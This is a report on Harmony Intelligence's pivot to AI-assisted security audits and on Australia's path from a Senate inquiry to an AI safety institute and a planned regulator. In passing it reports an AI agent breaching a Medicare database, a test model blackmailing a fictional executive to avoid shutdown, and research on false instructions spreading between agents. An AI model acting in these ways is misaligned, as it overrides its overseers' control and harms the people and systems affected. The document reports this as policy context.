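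The argument leaves out the time it takes to fix a flaw. A tool that finds one in minutes gives the defender a head start, but someone still has to write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else and install it. If that takes a fortnight, faster discovery solves only part of Browne's problem.

Harmony's main examples also fit its product badly. The announcement leads with deepfakes, which are fake video or audio of real people, and with the engineering firm Arup, which lost US$25 million when fraudsters used deepfakes to impersonate its executives. The fraudsters tricked an employee into transferring the money, so a scan of Arup's software would not have stopped them. According to Harmony, over half of British and American businesses had been targets of deepfake scams, "with 43% falling victim". Startup Daily reported this as scams succeeding 43% of the time, which is a different claim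 because one business can receive many attempts.

No source gives the reason for the change of direction. Pour came closest to explaining it when he told Stockhead that the world would need new tools and institutions as AI sped up decisions, with cybersecurity as "the first part" of the problem. The change also suited his background, as he had managed Plaid's first dedicated cybersecurity team and later worked as a security engineer at Trellis. Hacking was already one of the main subjects of Harmony's model evaluations. Money may have mattered too, though neither founder gives this explanation in the announcement or the press interviews. Only a few companies build frontier models, and in 2024 most of them could decline outside tests, whereas almost any business with a website might pay for a security check.

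### What Harmony does in 2026

By about March 2026, Pour's profile described Harmony as a seller of "AI-powered, human-verified" security audits. These audits are "white-box", meaning the auditor can read the customer's source code, whereas an outside attacker usually has to probe a running system. According to the CyberSecTools directory entry *Harmony Intelligence*, an AI agent examines the code of web applications and of the interfaces through which programs exchange data, and Harmony's experts then check the findings and rank them by their importance to the customer's business. The customer buys an audit and does not have to learn a new tool.

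This is a more modest service than the one Pour and Browne described in 2025. Human checking removes false alarms but brings back some of the delay that the automated tester was supposed to eliminate. It is consistent with official advice from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which tells organisations to adopt AI security tools, verify their results and fix what they find before attackers can use it. ASD also says that well-designed systems can get strong results from widely available AI, without the most advanced models. That helps a company as small as Harmony, which Built In lists with five employees, but its competitors can use the same AI.

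It is unclear whether Harmony still tests models for laboratories or governments. In March 2025 it still called itself a "trusted safety evaluator" and said it had helped the international network of AI safety institutes with cybersecurity tests. The agent exercise of July 2025 is the latest model testing that public sources link to the company. Pour's 2026 profile and the CyberSecTools entry mention only security audits. Harmony no longer advertises model testing, though it could have continued such work confidentially.

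### Are AI-powered attacks overwhelming defences?

Official agencies now share part of Pour's view. NCSC New Zealand's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence*, joint guidance from August 2026, says that attackers increasingly use AI to improve the speed, scale and sophistication of their work. Like Pour, it recommends that defenders use AI too, but it does not say that traditional defences have failed.

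Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the figure for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. This supports the part of Pour's argument about discovery, since AI does seem to find weaknesses faster than people did without it. It doesn't show that attackers are winning, because many of the people looking for flaws are defenders, who report them so that someone can repair them.

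On rough figures, the number of software flaws that attackers exploit has at least doubled since 2025, which means more urgent repairs for the people who maintain software. The share of flaws exploited has stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 that attackers have used, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025, when the total was below 50,000. A wave of successful AI attacks might have pushed the share up, but because the total has grown so much, the steady share does not necessarily count against Pour.

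Neither figure measures whether those people are coping. An exploited flaw counts the same whether it lets criminals into one company or thousands. The figures also leave out how soon an attack follows the discovery of a flaw and how long repairs take, and Pour and Browne's prediction depends on how those two times compare. Frauds like the one at Arup are not counted either.

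## The case for an Australian AI safety institute

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. According to Australians for AI Safety, the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore had moved to create one by August 2024. Australia had not, and that month Pour told a Senate inquiry that it should urgently create one.

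The Senate set up the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024 to examine AI's opportunities and effects for Australia. Witnesses discussed topics from copyright to election deepfakes, so the risks that concerned Pour were a small part of its work. Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* lists 245 submissions, including number 58 from Harmony Intelligence and number 211 from Hunter Jay, Pour's podcast co-host.

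Two months into the inquiry, Australia signed the Seoul Declaration, an international statement on AI safety. Campaigners said the signatories had committed to "create or expand" AI safety institutes. The government's AI Safety Institute describes the commitment more loosely on its website, as one "to advance the science of AI safety", which a country could arguably meet by paying for university research.

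### Pour's evidence

Pour gave evidence in Canberra on 16 August 2024, the day the committee also questioned Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. *Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon to front Senate AI inquiry* (Regan, 2024) describes it as the fifth public hearing. Pour appeared alongside Greg Sadler, who ran the policy charity Good Ancestors and spoke for the Australians for AI Safety campaign. More than 40 Australian AI experts had made a joint submission through the campaign.

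The campaign's press release quotes Pour's case for an institute, though it is unclear from the release whether he spoke those words at the hearing. He said the next generation of models "could pose grave risks to public safety", and that the results could be catastrophic if the government failed to remove those risks. He also said Australian businesses and researchers had world-leading skills but received far too little government support. He argued that an institute would help create "a powerful new export industry" and give Australia a voice abroad.

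Pour made a safety argument and an economic one, and neither depends on the other. An institute might be worth having even if it never led to any exports, and a testing industry could prosper without making anyone much safer.

Pour's four sentences don't explain how an institute would reduce the danger. Good Ancestors, his fellow witness's charity, was more specific. Its *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* proposed an institute that would evaluate advanced systems, drive research into their safety and work with its counterparts abroad. The charity also proposed changing import rules to make suppliers screen synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences, which would address one of the risks directly and would not need an institute.

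After the hearing, Good Ancestors and Pour's company, Harmony, jointly answered five sets of questions from senators. One set, from the independent senator David Pocock, was about how to fund and structure an institute.

Harmony also stood to gain, because testing AI was then its only business. An institute might have become a customer, and a larger export market would have helped the company too. The press release described Harmony's business, so readers could see the interest. Harmony's interest is a good reason to check Pour's claims, but it does not make them wrong. Other witnesses had interests as well. Microsoft sells AI, and its representative Lee Hickin told the same hearing that Australian industry would benefit from the country joining the network of institutes.

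### Does the argument hold?

The government had already accepted that the danger was possible when Australia and 27 other signatories backed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. The declaration said that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This is evidence that governments took the risk seriously, but not of how likely the harm was.

The evidence is stronger now. UK AISI found that models helped non-experts plan virus work, which is the kind of ability Pour was warning about. In June 2026 a rogue OpenAI agent also hacked a database belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026). That supports the warning about AI escaping control, but a breach of one database is much less serious than a catastrophe.

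Pour's claim about Australian skills is plausible, though the usual industry figures provide little evidence about it. Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 3* counts 544 companies whose main business in 2023 was AI, about 85% of them with 50 or fewer employees. They mostly sold data services, finished products and consulting. The Australian Government's (2026) response to the inquiry supports the claim better, because it lists AI evaluation among the country's research strengths.

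Pour and Simon Bush, chief executive of the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), agreed that Australia was spending too little on AI but differed on what the money should fund. The 2024–25 budget provided A$39.9 million over five years for AI policy and capability, and more than half of that went on moving the existing National AI Centre into the industry department. Bush complained to the committee that none of the money was going to industry.

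The hardest claim to defend is that an institute would lower risk. Companies overseas build the leading models, so an Australian institute needs their cooperation to test a model before release, and it cannot order them to change one. The British institute already tests many of the same models, and an Australian team might repeat its work.

The best reply is that a government needs people who can understand test results and ask their own questions. For example, an Australian team could check how an AI agent behaves on Australian government systems, which Britain has little reason to do. This is a good case for a small expert team. Pour hopes that government could "take these risks off the table", but no single country's testing could do that.

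The economic case relied on a forecast that the global market for AI assurance (services that check whether AI is safe) could be worth US$276 billion by the end of the decade. By January 2025, Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) was stating that the market "will", rather than "could", be worth that much. The charity pointed to Australia's record in mining safety, aviation standards and food biosecurity. But binding rules give businesses in those fields a reason to pay for safety services, and an institute that only advises creates much less demand.

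Good Ancestors also said that an institute would cost A$8–50 million a year, just 0.001–0.1% of the yearly benefits from faster adoption of AI. Those percentages appear to come from dividing the cost by the charity's estimate of the total that AI adoption might be worth to Australia in 2030, A$45–600 billion a year. Most of that value would presumably arrive with or without an institute, so the calculation shows that the cost is relatively small but doesn't establish that an institute would pay for itself.

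As for influence, Australia helped found the international network of institutes and, with help from Harmony and others, joined its 2025 tests before it had an institute. Permanent staff have since brought closer ties, with agreements in May 2026 that give Australia access to British and Canadian testing methods. This access is useful, but it is different from influencing what those countries or the AI companies do.

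### The risk of missing out

Some witnesses thought Australia was already talking too much about AI's dangers. At a hearing in May 2024, Bush said Australia ranked second-last in the world for deploying AI and blamed the government's long consultation on regulation for spreading "a fear and risk narrative". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told the same hearing that "the biggest risk Australia faces is the risk of missing out". Dudley-Nicholson reported both remarks in *AI race being lost in climate of fear, inquiry told*. In July, Anton van den Hengel, a machine-learning professor, told senators that a focus on risk had slowed AI adoption, according to the University of Adelaide's *'AI is the technology of our time'* (2024).

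These witnesses' views were closer to Pour's than the quotations suggest. Walsh also asked the government to consider a central AI regulator, which would have more power than an institute. The Kingston AI Group, which van den Hengel chaired, wanted a body to audit AI in business and government. In its *Submission to the Select Committee on adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2024), even Bush's association, the AIIA, supported regulation as long as it remained "fit for purpose". All three witnesses spoke before Pour, so none was answering him.

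Bush and Sadler disagreed mainly about why Australians were nervous about AI. Bush thought official talk of harm frightened people away from it, while Sadler thought people would hold back until the government showed that it was making AI safe. The campaign cited a Lowy Institute poll in which more than half of Australians said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, but that result fits either explanation. Choosing between them would require knowing whether trust rises after a government starts testing AI.

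Later events don't clearly favour either man. By April 2026, the government said, 40% of small and medium-sized businesses had adopted AI, and Australia ranked highly for consumer use. Two more years of debate about regulation had not prevented this adoption, and the institute can't be credited with it because it had not yet started work.

### What the committee reported

The committee tabled its final report on 27 November 2024. The report was 222 pages long and made 13 recommendations, according to Cyber Daily's *Select Committee on Adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024). In Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 2*, on regulation, the committee accepted that frontier models might have abilities that severely threaten public safety, such as designing chemical weapons. It called preventing catastrophic uses "a key consideration" for regulators.

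It said much less about an institute. It noted in one sentence that several participants wanted an oversight body, "such as an AI safety institute", but gave no view on the idea. Its three recommendations in that chapter all concern legislation. It called for a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI across the economy, with general-purpose models explicitly listed among those uses.

The committee cited Sadler's oral evidence in support of an institute, along with written submissions from several others. *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (Weatherall, Angus and colleagues, 2024), from a national research centre on automated decisions, was one of them. The committee did not cite Pour or Harmony in that discussion, or in the chapter on building an AI industry, where his export argument would have fitted. Pour was one of many people who asked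 for an institute, and nothing in the committee's discussion suggests that his evidence was decisive.

Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, went further than the committee by recommending that the government fund a national AI safety centre in the next budget, and quoted Sadler's evidence at length. The senator had earlier heard what Britain and Canada spent on their institutes and said that a similar sum "seems very doable to me". The two opposition senators on the committee, McGrath and Reynolds, dissented. In *Dissenting report*, they wanted AI policy to protect national security and democratic institutions without getting in the way of the opportunities AI offers.

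### The institute Australia built

The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute in November 2025, fifteen months after Pour's evidence. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, industry minister Tim Ayres and assistant minister for technology Andrew Charlton said it would evaluate new AI capabilities, share information across government and advise on where laws needed updating. The institute replaced a planned advisory body that was expected to develop mandatory rules for AI.

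In its formal response to the committee on 1 April 2026, the government said the institute would monitor and test frontier models but "will not be a regulator". It planned to keep relying on existing laws, such as those on privacy and consumer protection. It was going ahead with the institute, which the committee had mentioned in passing, but had not taken up the committee's main proposal, a dedicated AI law.

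The funding was modest. The table compares it with the amount Good Ancestors had proposed and with the Canadian and British budgets that Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget*.

| | Budget | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's institute | $29.8 million over four years | $7.5 million |
| Good Ancestors' proposal | $8–50 million a year | $8–50 million |
| Canada's institute | $50 million over five years | $10 million |
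| Britain's institute | $120 million a year | $120 million |

Australia's average and the $7.9 million a year promised from 2029–30 are both just below the bottom of the range that Good Ancestors proposed. Britain spends about 16 times as much as Australia. Canada spends only a little more than Australia, and roughly the same per head, since it has about one and a half times as many people. Australia's institute started with only $3.5 million in its first financial year.

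In a Senate hearing, Pocock criticised the budget and asked why the government had not announced that it had appointed Kate Conroy, the air force's AI lead, to run the institute's governance work. Ayres called the funding a "substantial investment" and said the institute would grow stronger. He also defended keeping it inside the industry department, as Britain and Canada had done with theirs.

Some specialists worried about that arrangement. Good Ancestors polled 139 people with expertise in AI safety and policy, and Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported that respondents were excited about the institute but feared red tape would put off the best recruits. The early hiring was encouraging, since by July 2026 the team included people who had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind.

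### What it has done so far

Charlton gave the fullest account of the institute's work in a speech in Sydney in July 2026. In *AI Safety Forum*, he said the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. He did not name the models or give any results. His examples of AI misbehaving came from other people's research, including a test in which a model facing shutdown blackmailed a fictional executive in 96% of trials.

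Charlton also described two research projects. In the first, the institute is working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. For example, a false instruction might spread from agent to agent without any single company being able to see the whole problem. The topic is a sensible choice for a small team, because Slattery and colleagues had found that few existing lists of AI risks covered it. The second project, led by the national science agency, CSIRO, is on how people can supervise highly capable AI, and Charlton expected results later in 2026.

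The institute also says it has memorandums of understanding on safety and security with frontier AI laboratories. Such agreements could give a testing body the access it needs, but the institute doesn't say on its website what the laboratories have promised.

The institute Pour wanted does the work Good Ancestors had outlined: it tests models, supports research and cooperates with institutes abroad. It was not set up urgently, and began work nearly two years after the hearing. Its stated goals don't include building an export industry. Charlton instead made Sadler's argument, telling the Sydney audience that people would not use AI they did not trust, so safety was "the enabler" of AI's benefits.

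Jay was glad of the institute but unhappy with the government's wider response. Jay's summary in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* accuses the government of "ignoring physical safety risks posed by AI" and of moving far too slowly. "Ignoring" is too strong, because the government's response mentions a group of agencies working on AI and synthetic biology and assigns the institute to test frontier models. But most of the document is about other subjects, including jobs, copyright and data centres.

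The complaint about speed is easier to support. The government took 16 months to answer the committee. It argued that AI would not cause large job losses soon, but based this on an analysis of what GPT-4 could do, and that model was three years old by then.

### From adviser to regulator

After the Medicare breach, the government decided that advice was not enough, and on 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for mandatory safeguards and a new AI safety regulator. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that companies would have to report security breaches and accept independent checks of frontier models. Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reported that the regulator would be able to penalise them. The standards would cover every frontier AI company that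 wants to operate in Australia.

This would deal with the institute's lack of power over the companies it tests. It goes beyond what Pour's quoted evidence asked for, and is closer to the mandatory evaluations he called for two months later in his talk to researchers. It would also give Australian testing companies a better chance of business if the government lets private firms carry out the checks. The Associated Press report *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (The New Indian Express, 2026) described the plan as a response to the breach.
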